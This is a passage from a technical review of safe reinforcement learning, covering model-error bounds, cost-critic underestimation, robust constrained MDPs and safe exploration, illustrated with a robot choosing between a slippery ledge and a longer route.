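Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma is too pessimistic at long horizons, because it lets the misplaced probability grow until it exceeds 100%. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of this overlap, which leads to the bound

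1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

No tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions. The bound is 0.83 at a horizon of 10 and 50 at a horizon of 100, so at the longer horizon an error of 1% per step can become an error of half the maximum cost.

For episodes of H steps, *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives a version that shows which errors matter:

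V − V̂ ≤ Σ E_π |E_P[V̂_{h+1}] − E_P̂[V̂_{h+1}]|, with the sum running from h = 0 to H − 1.

Here P and P̂ are the true and modeled transition probabilities, V̂_{h+1} is the predicted cost from the next step onward, and E_π averages over the states that the policy visits at step h. An error in P̂ therefore affects the cost estimate only if the possible next states differ in predicted future cost. A slip on an open floor moves the robot a few centimeters and changes little, but a slip on the ledge can make it fall. So even a model that predicts transitions equally accurately everywhere can make its largest cost errors near hazards.

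How fast the error grows with the number of steps depends on the kind of harm. A fall happens at most once per episode, so an error of 0.01 in θ changes the fall probability over five steps by at most 5 percentage points. The actual difference between θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02 is 4.7 points over five steps and 24 points over 50. If harm can recur at every step, an early error affects all later costs. With 1% of the probability misplaced and a cost of up to 1 per step, the error bound is 0.45 for 10 steps and 49.5 for 100.

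*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a version for models whose accuracy the analyst has measured only on the collected data. This version adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. A model fitted almost entirely to data from the long route can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about a policy that uses the ledge.

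### Dangerous states can be noisier

If outcomes vary more near a hazard, the agent needs more data there to reach the same precision. The standard error of an average over n samples is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one outcome, so if σ is four times as large, the agent needs 16 times as many samples. When the outcome is whether the agent slips, which happens with probability θ, σ² is θ(1 − θ). Estimating θ with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 2,500 steps when θ = 0.01 but 40,000 when θ = 0.2.

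This argument concerns absolute precision. If the operator wants a standard error of 20% of θ, the safer surface still takes about 2,500 steps, while the more slippery one takes only 100. A short trial is also enough to show that a surface with θ = 0.2 breaks a 5% limit. Noise is a greater obstacle when the unknown quantity varies widely, such as how far a vehicle skids or how much damage a collision causes.

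Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, built simulated tasks with noise of this kind. In one, a running robot's commands become noisy only above a certain speed. In another, a robot arm's grip becomes unreliable over part of a table, so the arm may drop the box it is carrying. The researchers chose where to put the noise, so these tasks do not show how often real hazards are noisier than their surroundings.

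### Training favors underestimated costs

Many agents train a cost critic instead of using a model to predict cost. The critic is a neural network that estimates the total future cost of taking an action in a state. Its estimates contain errors, and an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose cost the critic underestimates.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 12 only if both are 12, so it averages 9. With ten actions, the lowest estimate averages about 8.0. Each estimate is correct on average, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the lowest.

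The bias then spreads because a critic's training target for an action is the immediate cost plus the critic's own estimate of the cost from the next state onward. If an agent chooses between two such actions at each of five steps, with new errors each time, the critic's estimate at the start will be about 5 too low.

Errors in estimated cost also do more harm than errors in estimated reward. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a reward critic can be far off and still useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the algorithm has to compare cost with a fixed limit. If two actions have true costs of 10 and 12 and the critic estimates 7 and 9, the ranking is right, but under a limit of 8 the first action wrongly appears acceptable.

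Wu and colleagues measured the bias in a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. They estimated the true cost of each policy by running it for 100 episodes. The critic severely underestimated this cost, and the policies often broke the limit.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same problem in constrained policy optimization and in the Lagrangian controller of Stooke and colleagues. During training, the critics' cost estimates for various states were consistently lower than average costs over 1,000 episodes. They argue that the bias is most harmful in high-cost regions, because an agent over its cost limit adjusts its policy to minimize estimated cost. A dangerous state can then look safe and attract the agent with its high reward.

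The measurements show that the bias exists more clearly than they show where it occurs, because they do not separate high-cost states from low-cost ones. The theoretical argument for policies that change gradually also has a gap, since it assumes that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of a policy improved with the true costs.

### Adding cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, raises the critic's estimates near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. The agent stores the unsafe states that its most recent policy visited. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an additional "intrinsic" cost,

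c_I = √(Σ ξ/(l_i² + ξ)),

where l_i is the distance to the i-th stored state and ξ = 0.001. If all ten stored states coincide with the current one, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The agent rescales this number, multiplies it by a weight β and adds it to the environment's own cost when it trains the critic.

The weight rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent episodes, and falls when they are above. Another factor shrinks β over time, so the additional cost eventually disappears. MICE also limits how much one update can change the policy, because a memory of one policy's hazards may be of little use to a very different policy.

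The experiments used eight simulated tasks: four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each method had six training runs and a cost limit of 25. MICE broke the cost limit less than the ordinary methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critic's error approached zero, while the other critics' estimates remained too low.

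Two further comparisons suggest why it worked. Using the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it, and Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. The benefit therefore depends on both where the additional cost applies and how large it is.

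The paper's guarantees are much weaker than its experimental results. The convergence proof assumes a finite table of states and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, including the dangerous ones. A second theorem limits the expected cost after one update to

d − I + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the total weighted intrinsic cost, φ limits the size of the update, and ε is the largest expected change in cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε. It exceeds the whole cost limit of 25 once ε passes 0.018.

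MICE also cannot help with hazards the agent has never encountered, because its memory contains only unsafe states the agent has visited. For applications such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples costs too much, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.

### Combining several critics

Another remedy is to train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, as *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration (2020)* does. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data.

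Wu and colleagues instead train several critics on the same data, from different starting weights, and use

Q_UCB = average estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates.

With k = 2, the estimate was an approximate upper bound on the measured costs in two example tasks. Using it rules out some acceptable policies and can reduce reward. An added term limits this loss by keeping training steady near a good policy. The agent then collects more data in that area, the critics' estimates converge, and the combined estimate moves down toward the true cost. This term made it possible to use k = 0.5.

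*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set. Underestimating costs is especially harmful here because the agent cannot try an action during training and discover that it is worse than expected.

The method uses four critics and sets its upper cost estimate k = 2 standard deviations above their average. Suppose the critics estimate costs of 6, 8, 9 and 13, and the limit is 10. The average is 9, but the standard deviation is 2.55, so the upper estimate is 14.1 and the method treats the policy as unsafe. Training reduces cost when the upper estimate is well above the limit and increases reward when it is well below. When the estimate is near the limit, training combines the two goals and removes the part of each adjustment that works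 against the other. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to the behavior in the data.

The table compares this method with a Lagrangian method and a form of Q-learning that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, on four simulated running tasks. Each cell gives reward followed by cost. A reward of 1 matches the best episode in the data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Simulated robot | Guo and colleagues | Lagrangian method | Pessimistic Q-learning |
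|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.99, 8.40 | −1.01, 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.86, 0.00 | 1.06, 63.94 | 0.71, 14.7 |
| Hopper | 0.68, 0.79 | 0.81, 14.92 | 0.57, 0.00 |
| Walker | 0.74, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.07 | 0.08, 0.96 |

Of the seven methods in the full comparison, only Guo and colleagues' stayed within the limit on all four tasks. The comparison tested complete methods, so it does not show how much the upper estimate contributed. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the data are varied enough to evaluate policies accurately, but data from a cautious policy often are not.

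*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses the highest estimate from four critics and describes this as a heuristic. The earlier example shows why it is not a guarantee. With ten actions, taking the highest of four independent estimates for each action raises the expected minimum from 8.0 to 10.1, close to the true cost of 10. With two actions the expected minimum is 11.5, which is too high, and with 100 actions it is 8.0, which is too low. If all four critics make the same errors, taking the highest estimate corrects nothing, however many actions there are.

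### Telling noise from ignorance

An agent that looks only at how much outcomes vary cannot tell a noisy state from an unfamiliar one. Suppose the robot has taken 10,000 steps on a surface with θ = 0.2 and 20 steps on one with θ = 0.01. The variance of a single step's outcome is about 16 times as large on the first surface, but the variance of the estimate of θ is about 31 times as large on the second. A robot that explores wherever outcomes vary most will return to the first surface, where it has little left to learn and slips far more often.

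Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this distinction in a small grid world. A path along a cliff has an expected return of 4.8, but at each ledge square there is a 5% chance that wind blows the agent off. A safe path always returns 4. The agent uses two networks that each predict a distribution of returns. It treats variation that appears in both predictions as noise and differences between the predictions as ignorance. It avoids actions with noisy outcomes and explores actions on which the networks disagree.

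Agents that penalized noise learned to take the safe path. But one version measured noise by the spread of a single network's predictions, which at first also includes uncertainty due to limited training. This version overestimated the noise, took longer to identify the safe path and fell more often while learning.

Vlastelica and colleagues made the problem harder with a maze in which three bridges cross a pool of lava. The longest bridge has walls, a shorter one has none, and random gusts of wind blow across the shortest. Their agent trains five networks. It measures noise by the variance each network predicts, and its own ignorance by how much the networks disagree. When the planner used only average predicted cost, the agent found one route and stopped exploring. Adding a bonus for disagreement led it to explore the rest of the maze. The researchers stress that the bonus should not reward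 noise, because the agent could then get stuck exploring the windy bridge.

Both planners then used the same model, trained on data from the whole maze. The planner that used average cost reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. Adding a penalty for noise raised this to as much as 96%, although very large penalties made the agent move too slowly. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from how the planner handled noise. Both experiments used small worlds designed to separate noise from ignorance, so they show that confusing the two can cause accidents, but not how often it does.

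### Where the pattern fails

Dangerous places are sometimes the best known, because data on them are scarce mainly when agents or their operators avoid them. If θ = 0.02 and the robot takes the ledge in every one of 1,000 episodes, it falls about 96 times and collects about 4,800 ledge steps. Its upper bound on θ is then about 0.024, and the data leave little doubt that the ledge breaks the limit. In Mitta and colleagues' bridge experiment, an ordinary Q-learning agent with a penalty for unsafe states entered them an average of 990 times in 1,500 episodes.

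Simulators can supply such data without real accidents. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) first trained agents in a range of simulated environments, where catastrophic states did no harm and generally did not end the episode. The agents learned to predict both movement and danger. In a new environment, they avoided action sequences with a high predicted chance of catastrophe and continued to update their models. On tasks that included driving a wider car and balancing a longer pole, they earned more reward with fewer failures than agents using other adaptation methods.

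Such training makes hazards familiar, but the new environment may still differ from the simulated ones. In the balancing task, the poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 units long during training and up to 2.5 units long in the tests. An agent can have a lot of data on falling poles and still be uncertain how a much longer one will move.

Unfamiliar places can also be harmless. If the robot has never entered an empty storeroom, its upper bound on the probability of a fall there is 1, the same as for an untested ledge. A planner that relies on these bounds will avoid both. Visit counts alone cannot distinguish the storeroom from the ledge, but a floor plan showing that the storeroom is level would justify a different prior or model.

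Estimates of uncertainty can be wrong when data are scarce. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that an agent may then avoid places because it overestimates the uncertainty there, or enter unsafe places because it underestimates the uncertainty.

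## Planning for the worst plausible parameters

With an uncertainty set, a planner no longer has to trust a single estimate. It can look for a policy that stays within the cost limit under every model the data have not ruled out. The standard formulation is the robust CMDP. If 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, and J_R(π, P) and J_C(π, P) are the expected reward and cost of policy π when the true transition probabilities are P, the problem is to

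maximize min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_R(π, P) subject to max_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_C(π, P) ≤ d.

The model that gives the worst reward may not be the one that gives the worst cost. Safety depends only on the constraint, so a designer who wants less caution can use the reward at the point estimate instead of the worst-case reward and leave the constraint unchanged.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that a robust policy is at least as likely to achieve its worst-case return or better as the uncertainty set is to contain the true model. The same reasoning applies to cost. If a procedure produces sets that contain the true model for 95% of data sets, the resulting policies meet the cost limit for at least 95% of data sets. Choosing the size of the set by hand provides no such confidence level.

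### What caution costs on the ledge

After one slip in 100 trial steps, the exact binomial bound allows θ to be as high as 0.047 and the fall probability as high as 21%. This exceeds the 5% limit, so a robot that has to commit to one route will always take the long one. To measure more finely how much caution restricts the robot, suppose the operator again lets it pick its route at random in each episode. If it picks the ledge with probability q, its worst-case fall probability is 0.212q, so the limit allows the ledge in at most 24% of episodes.

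Suppose also that the short route gives a reward of 10 and the long route 6, whether or not the robot falls. A planner that trusts the estimate θ = 0.01 always uses the ledge and gets 10, while the robust plan averages about 6.9. If θ is really 0.02, always using the ledge leads to a fall in 9.6% of episodes, compared with about 2.3% for the robust plan. An operator who knew that θ was 0.02 could have used the ledge in 52% of episodes, for an average reward of 8.1. If θ is really 0.01, always using the ledge is within the limit, and the robust plan unnecessarily gives up 3.1 units of reward per episode.

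More data reduces this loss. With 10 slips in 1,000 steps, the robust plan can use the ledge in 61% of episodes and earn 8.4. With 100 slips in 10,000 steps, these figures rise to 87% and 9.5.

### Finding the worst case one state at a time

The ledge has one unknown parameter, so its worst case is easy to find. In larger problems, the planner works backward from the end of the episode. For a policy π and episodes of H steps, the worst-case expected cost from state s at step h is

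C_h(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [c(s, a) + max_{P ∈ 𝒫_{s,a}} Σ_{s′} P(s′) C_{h+1}(s′)],

where 𝒫_{s,a} contains the plausible next-state distributions after action a in state s, and C_{H+1} = 0. This is the robust Bellman recursion. The maximum shifts as much probability as the set allows toward the most expensive next states. On the ledge, the worst-case fall probability is 0.047 with one step left, then 0.091, 0.133, 0.174 and finally 0.212 with all five steps left.

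Researchers often describe this as a game against an opponent called nature, which chooses the model after seeing the policy. The recursion is valid if nature can choose the worst distribution in each state independently of its choices in other states, a property called rectangularity. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, distinguish several versions. In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a mixture of r unknown distributions with known weights, and nature chooses each of the r distributions separately.

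Rectangularity makes the computation feasible because it replaces one very large search with a small one for each state and action. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an efficiency guarantee for sa-rectangular sets that limit how far each transition probability can differ from its estimate.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Grand-Clément's proof uses a network in which only one location gives a reward, so the worst-case parameters keep the agent away from that location for as long as possible. The proof restricts the allowed parameters so that the longest delay comes from a tour that visits every location exactly once before returning. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether the network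 has such a tour, and deciding that is a classic hard problem.

The disadvantage of a rectangular set is that it lets nature combine circumstances that cannot occur together. Suppose a robot crosses two exposed ledges on opposite sides of a building, and the wind blows from the west a fraction p of the time and from the east otherwise. The slip probability is 0.04p on the first ledge and 0.04(1 − p) on the second. For any single p, the robot falls in at most 4% of episodes, which meets a 5% limit. A rectangular set lets nature use p = 1 on the first ledge and p = 0 on the second, which raises the worst case to 7.8% and rules out an acceptable route. On the original ledge, rectangularity doesn't change the worst case, because a higher θ increases the risk at all five positions, so nature would choose θ = 0.047 everywhere anyway.

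### Why the Lagrangian method loses its guarantee

The first algorithms for robust CMDPs adapted methods for ordinary ones. In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues applied a Lagrangian method, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, to continuous control with an inaccurate model. The same year, Russel and colleagues put worst-case values into a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Wang, Miao and Zou objected in 2022 that the worst-case model changes whenever the policy does. The 2020 updates do not account for this change, so they do not follow the true gradient of the worst-case value and have no convergence guarantee. Wang, Miao and Zou proposed a robust Lagrangian method, but their analysis assumed strong duality, meaning that there is no duality gap.

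Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that strong duality can fail in the robust problem. In an ordinary CMDP, some policy achieves any given average of two policies' state-visit frequencies. The usual proof of strong duality relies on this property. In the robust problem, each policy has its own worst-case model, so the average may not correspond to any policy.

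The paper's counterexample has two states, which we can call "work" and "maintenance". At work, the agent can stay or request maintenance, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After maintenance, the agent returns to work. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of maintenance. The numerical illustration sets this minimum at 1, which no policy can reach, but the paper's formulas also give a gap for a feasible minimum of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.5, three policies compare as follows.

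| Probability of requesting maintenance | Worst-case reward | Worst-case maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 42% | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The best policy requests maintenance 42% of the time. A Lagrangian method maximizes worst-case reward plus λ times the amount by which maintenance exceeds 0.1. When λ is below about 2.45, never requesting maintenance scores highest, and when λ is above 2.45, always requesting it does. At 2.45 both score 1.755, but the best policy scores only 1.727. No value of λ leads training to the best policy, so training produces a policy that either violates the requirement or loses 16% of the achievable reward. In the ordinary ledge problem, by contrast, the right mixture of routes at least ties with the two pure routes at the critical λ.

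Ma, Chen and colleagues caution that some Lagrangian methods may still succeed despite a duality gap, although the usual reason to expect success no longer holds. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues restored strong duality in 2024 by changing the problem so that the agent draws a deterministic policy at random before each run. In the example, the agent can meet the requirement on average and earn 1.755 by always requesting maintenance in 45% of runs and never requesting it in the other 55%. An operator may not accept so many runs without maintenance.

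### Training without a multiplier

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the method that Ma, Chen and colleagues propose, does not use λ. It keeps a record d₀ of the reward it has already achieved safely. At each iteration, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case constraint values, and then does one of the following:

- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, it updates the policy to improve that constraint and ignores reward.
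- If the policy meets the constraints but its reward is more than δ below d₀, it updates the policy to improve reward.
- If the policy passes both tests, it saves the policy and sets d₀ to the policy's reward.

Taken literally, the last step leaves the policy unchanged, so training would stop at the first policy that passes. A working implementation also has to improve reward at that point. The earlier algorithm CRPO switches between reward and constraints in a similar way, but it does not keep track of the best safe policy it has found.

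After T iterations, RRPO's reward falls short of the best feasible reward by an amount of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest distance between any two models in the uncertainty set. The possible constraint violation has the same form. The first version of the paper omitted the term in c, and a revision added it after a public review exposed an error in the proof. More training cannot remove this term, which is largest when the agent has the least data. On the ledge after 100 steps, c is about 0.047, which is close to the cost limit of 0.05 even before it is multiplied by the constant in the bound.

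The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, even under its worst-case model. The paper suggests starting episodes in random states to achieve this. For the robot, that would mean starting some episodes on the ledge, which is reasonable only in a simulator.

Ma, Chen and colleagues first tested RRPO in a 4-by-6 grid, where a short path to the goal runs close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. The discounted cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid had to stay below 0.2. Moves always succeeded during training but could slip in the test. CRPO learned the short path and RRPO the longer one. In a second task, an underpowered car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06. When the researchers raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO.

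These comparisons mainly show the benefit of planning for a worst case, because CRPO does not plan for one. A third experiment, with a simulated running robot and a limit on energy use, compared RRPO with other robust methods. A robust method without a constraint earned the most reward but broke the energy limit. Within the limit, RRPO earned more than a robust Lagrangian method.

No method can solve every robust CMDP efficiently unless P = NP. Kitamura and colleagues proved that deciding whether any policy meets several robust constraints at once is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. Rectangularity makes each worst case easy to compute, but different constraints can have different worst cases that require different policies.

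Their paper also refutes an efficiency guarantee that Kitamura's team published in 2025 for a different multiplier-free method. The counterexample has three states and two possible models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost, although a very different policy has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps can get stuck at the first policy, because a small change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other.

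### How many samples robust planning needs

RRPO's analysis counts policy updates and assumes that worst-case values are available at each one. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) instead counts the samples a planner must draw from a simulator. It also shows that the best policy may need to track how much of its safety requirement it has already met.

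In their example, the constraint requires an agent to collect at least one unit of "utility". The agent first passes through one of two states, and nature controls the probabilities. One state gives a unit of reward and the other a unit of utility. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between a unit of reward and a unit of utility. An agent that remembers its path can always choose whichever it is missing and finish with one unit of each. An agent that sees only the final state has to guard against both possibilities. If nature can make either path up to 75% likely, this agent's worst-case reward is at most 0.5.

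With memory, it also matters whether nature fixes one model for the whole run or can change it at every step. For one policy with a utility requirement of 0.5 and the same 75% limit on nature, the worst-case utility is exactly 0.5 under a fixed model but 0.375 under a changing one. Ganguly and Ghosh plan for the changing model. Any policy that meets the requirement under a changing model also meets it under a fixed one, but if θ never changes, planning this way is stricter than necessary.

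Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), adds the remaining requirement to the state, so that the agent no longer has to remember its path. It draws next states from the simulator for every step, state and action, and works backward from the last step. At each combination of state and remaining requirement, it solves a small linear program for the mix of actions with the highest worst-case reward that still meets the requirement. For sets based on total variation, which limit how much probability nature can move, the number of samples is of order

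|S||A|H⁵/ε²,

ignoring logarithms. With high probability, the policy then misses the requirement by at most ε. Its reward is within ε of the best in a comparison class, which contains only policies that meet the requirement on every path nature can produce.

This class can be very small. A policy that ever uses the ledge can fall, and a single fall counts as 1 against a limit of 0.05. For the robot, the class therefore contains only the long route, and the guarantee is for a reward of about 6. RCVI works with the expected constraint, so it may do better, but the theorem does not quantify the improvement.

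With a total-variation set, even the long route can be ruled out, because the set includes models that move some probability to any state, including a fall. The theorem then gives no guarantee about reward. Sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, avoid this because they include only transitions that the simulator allows. The number of samples required then grows by a factor of 1/(ρ²ζ²), where ρ is the radius of the set and ζ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. For ρ = 0.05 and an accident with probability 0.01, this factor is 4 million.

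Ganguly and Ghosh tested RCVI on two small problems, using sets of this second kind with ρ = 0.05. In River-swim, a swimmer moves among six islands against a current, and the island with the highest reward also has the highest cost. Garnet is a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. After training, the researchers altered the transition probabilities and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The table gives average reward followed by average cost.

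| Method | River-swim (cost limit 4.5) | Garnet (cost limit 15) |
|---|---|---|
| RCVI | 5.50, 4.41 | 21.01, 14.96 |
| RRPO | 5.00, 6.00 | 20.15, 19.85 |
| Robust natural policy gradient | 6.05, 8.23 | 22.95, 23.55 |
| Kitamura's 2025 method | 14.11, 9.21 | 20.54, 22.77 |
| Robust CRPO | 12.78, 11.55 | 31.15, 24.12 |

Only RCVI stayed within both limits. The researchers deliberately chose limits that the other methods could not meet, and with looser limits all five methods met them during training. The results therefore show that tracking the remaining requirement can help when the limit is tight, but not that the other methods usually fail. RCVI's margin on Garnet is only 0.04, and 100 episodes are too few to show that the true average is below 15 unless costs vary very little between episodes.

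### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics argue that worst-case planning gives up too much reward to guard against improbable parameter values. The ledge data are much more likely when θ is 0.01 than when it is 0.047, yet the robust plan depends entirely on the higher value. The table shows the gains and risks of less cautious rules, using the same single slip in 100 steps and a posterior computed from a uniform prior on θ.

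| When the 5% limit must hold | Share of episodes on the ledge | Average reward | Posterior probability of breaking the limit | Fall rate if θ = 0.047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For every θ in the 95% set | 24% | 6.9 | 5% | 5% |
| With posterior probability 80% | 36% | 7.4 | 20% | 7.7% |
| On average over the posterior | 54% | 8.2 | 42% | 11% |
| At the estimate θ = 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 72% | 21% |

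Soft-robust planning averages over the posterior, so it accounts for how plausible each θ is. It recovers about 40% of the lost reward. But a robot at a single site has only one θ, and there is a 42% probability that this value puts it over the limit. The rule is easier to defend for an operator with robots at many sites, if slip probabilities vary independently across sites as the posterior describes. The fall rate across the fleet would then average about 5%, although many sites would exceed the limit.

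A percentile constraint requires the policy to meet the limit with a chosen posterior probability. At 95%, it gives almost the same plan for the ledge as the robust constraint. The two constraints differ more when several parameters are unknown. If each of the five positions has its own slip probability and 20 of the 100 trials, separate bounds allow a fall probability of up to 72%, because all five slip probabilities can be at their upper bounds at once. With independent uniform priors, the fall probability has a 95% chance of being below about 40%. A planner that uses this percentile can send the robot along the ledge almost twice as often as one that uses the separate bounds.

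With a percentile criterion, however, the operator's guarantee depends on a prior. A percentile also does not measure how bad the excluded cases are, so the remaining 5% could include a surface on which the robot nearly always falls. The robust Bellman recursion cannot compute a percentile of total cost, because that percentile does not separate into one calculation per state.

Another response is to plan for the worst case within a smaller set. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012), cited by Ma, Chen and colleagues, limits how many places can have extreme values at once. If only one of the five ledge positions can be at its upper bound while the others stay at their estimates, the worst-case fall probability drops from 72% to 29%. But the 100 trial steps do not show that only one position is worse than estimated. If two are, the plan can break the limit, and the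 original 95% confidence no longer applies. An r-rectangular set also gives less cautious plans than an sa-rectangular one and remains easy to compute with, provided that the assumed mixture is correct.

More data can shrink the set without new assumptions about how the parameters are related. But collecting data about the ledge means sending the robot onto it while the risk is still uncertain.

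## Collecting data without breaking the constraint

An agent can learn about a risky option without breaking its constraint, but only if it already knows a safe policy. Suppose the robot had two untested routes, one where it always falls and one where it never does, and could not tell which was which. However it chose, even at random, its probability of falling on the first run would be at least 50% under one of the two possible arrangements, so no algorithm can meet a 5% limit under both.

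Researchers therefore assume that the agent has a safe starting policy, such as the robot's long route. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, consider such a policy necessary because the constraint has to hold from the first episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, suggest getting one from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

The starting policy usually has to be strictly safe, which means that its cost is below the limit. The agent can use the difference to explore. Suppose the operator again lets the robot pick its route at random in each episode. If the long route never leads to a fall, the robot can take the ledge in 5% of episodes before it knows anything about θ, because it would stay within the 5% limit even if every crossing ended in a fall. If the long route led to a fall 4% of the time, the robot could take the ledge in only about 1% of episodes,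 and at 5% it could never take the ledge.

If the operator applied the limit to each crossing instead of to the average over both routes, the robot could not make even its first crossing.

### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

Most methods with a safety guarantee repeat the same cycle:

1. Start from the policy known to be safe.
2. Use the data collected so far to build an uncertainty set.
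3. Allow only policies that meet the cost limit under the worst model in the set.
4. Among these, choose the policy with the highest reward under favorable assumptions about whatever is still uncertain.
5. Run it for an episode, add the new data and return to step 2.

Pessimism about cost keeps the agent safe, while optimism about reward leads it to try unfamiliar actions. As the uncertainty set shrinks, more policies pass the test in step 3.

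The table shows the robot going through this cycle, assuming θ is 0.01 and slips occur at exactly the expected rate. For simplicity, the robot updates its bound only at the points shown. The last column gives the approximate number of episodes the robot needs to reach the next row.

| Ledge data | Worst-case fall probability per crossing | Allowed share of episodes on the ledge | Episodes to next row |
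|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 410 |
| 1 slip in 100 steps | 21% | 24% | 260 |
| 4 in 400 | 11% | 46% | 270 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8.2% | 61% | 3,000 |
| 100 in 10,000 | 5.8% | 87% | – |

With four slips in 400 steps, for example, the 95% upper bound on θ is 0.023. This corresponds to a fall probability of 11% per crossing, so the robot can take the ledge in 0.05/0.109, or 46%, of episodes. By the last row it has fallen about 100 times in 3,900 episodes, a rate of 2.5%, which is half the limit. (Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, so the robot would need somewhat wider bounds for all of them to hold together.)

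### Guarantees for small models

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses while learning. It is the difference in expected reward between the best safe policy and the policy the agent ran, summed over all K episodes. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that an agent can achieve this rate without ever running an unsafe policy. Their algorithm OptPess-LP works with a finite number of states and actions and unknown rewards, costs and transition probabilities. To the estimated cost of each state-action pair at each step, it adds a penalty of

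(1 + H|S|) √(Z/N),

where N is the number of visits to that pair at that step, H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| is the number of states and Z is a logarithmic term. The penalty covers errors in both the cost and the transition probabilities. The algorithm also adds a bonus to the estimated reward. The bonus is larger than the penalty because the penalty may rule out the best policy at first, and the agent still needs an incentive to explore toward it.

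The agent runs its starting policy until that policy's penalized cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost c₀ and the limit d. It then solves a linear program before each episode to find the policy with the highest reward, including the bonus, among those whose penalized cost is at most d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs meets the limit.

The penalty is so large that this guarantee has little practical value. With 10 states, two actions, 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.05 between c₀ and d (as for the long route), the agent would run its starting policy for about 60 billion episodes, even if all its estimates were exact and the policy always followed the same path. When Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm for two small simulated problems, it kept choosing the starting policy for long stretches.

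A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs less prior knowledge. It requires the cost c₀ of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. The algorithm adjusts a penalty multiplier and tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks over time. The total violation then stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

This total can hide dangerous episodes because negative differences between expected cost and the limit cancel positive ones. With a 5% limit on the probability of a fall, 100 episodes at 10% and 100 at 0% give a total violation of zero. The constant can also be very large because it depends on H⁴|S|³|A|/(d − c₀)², which is 8 billion in the example above.

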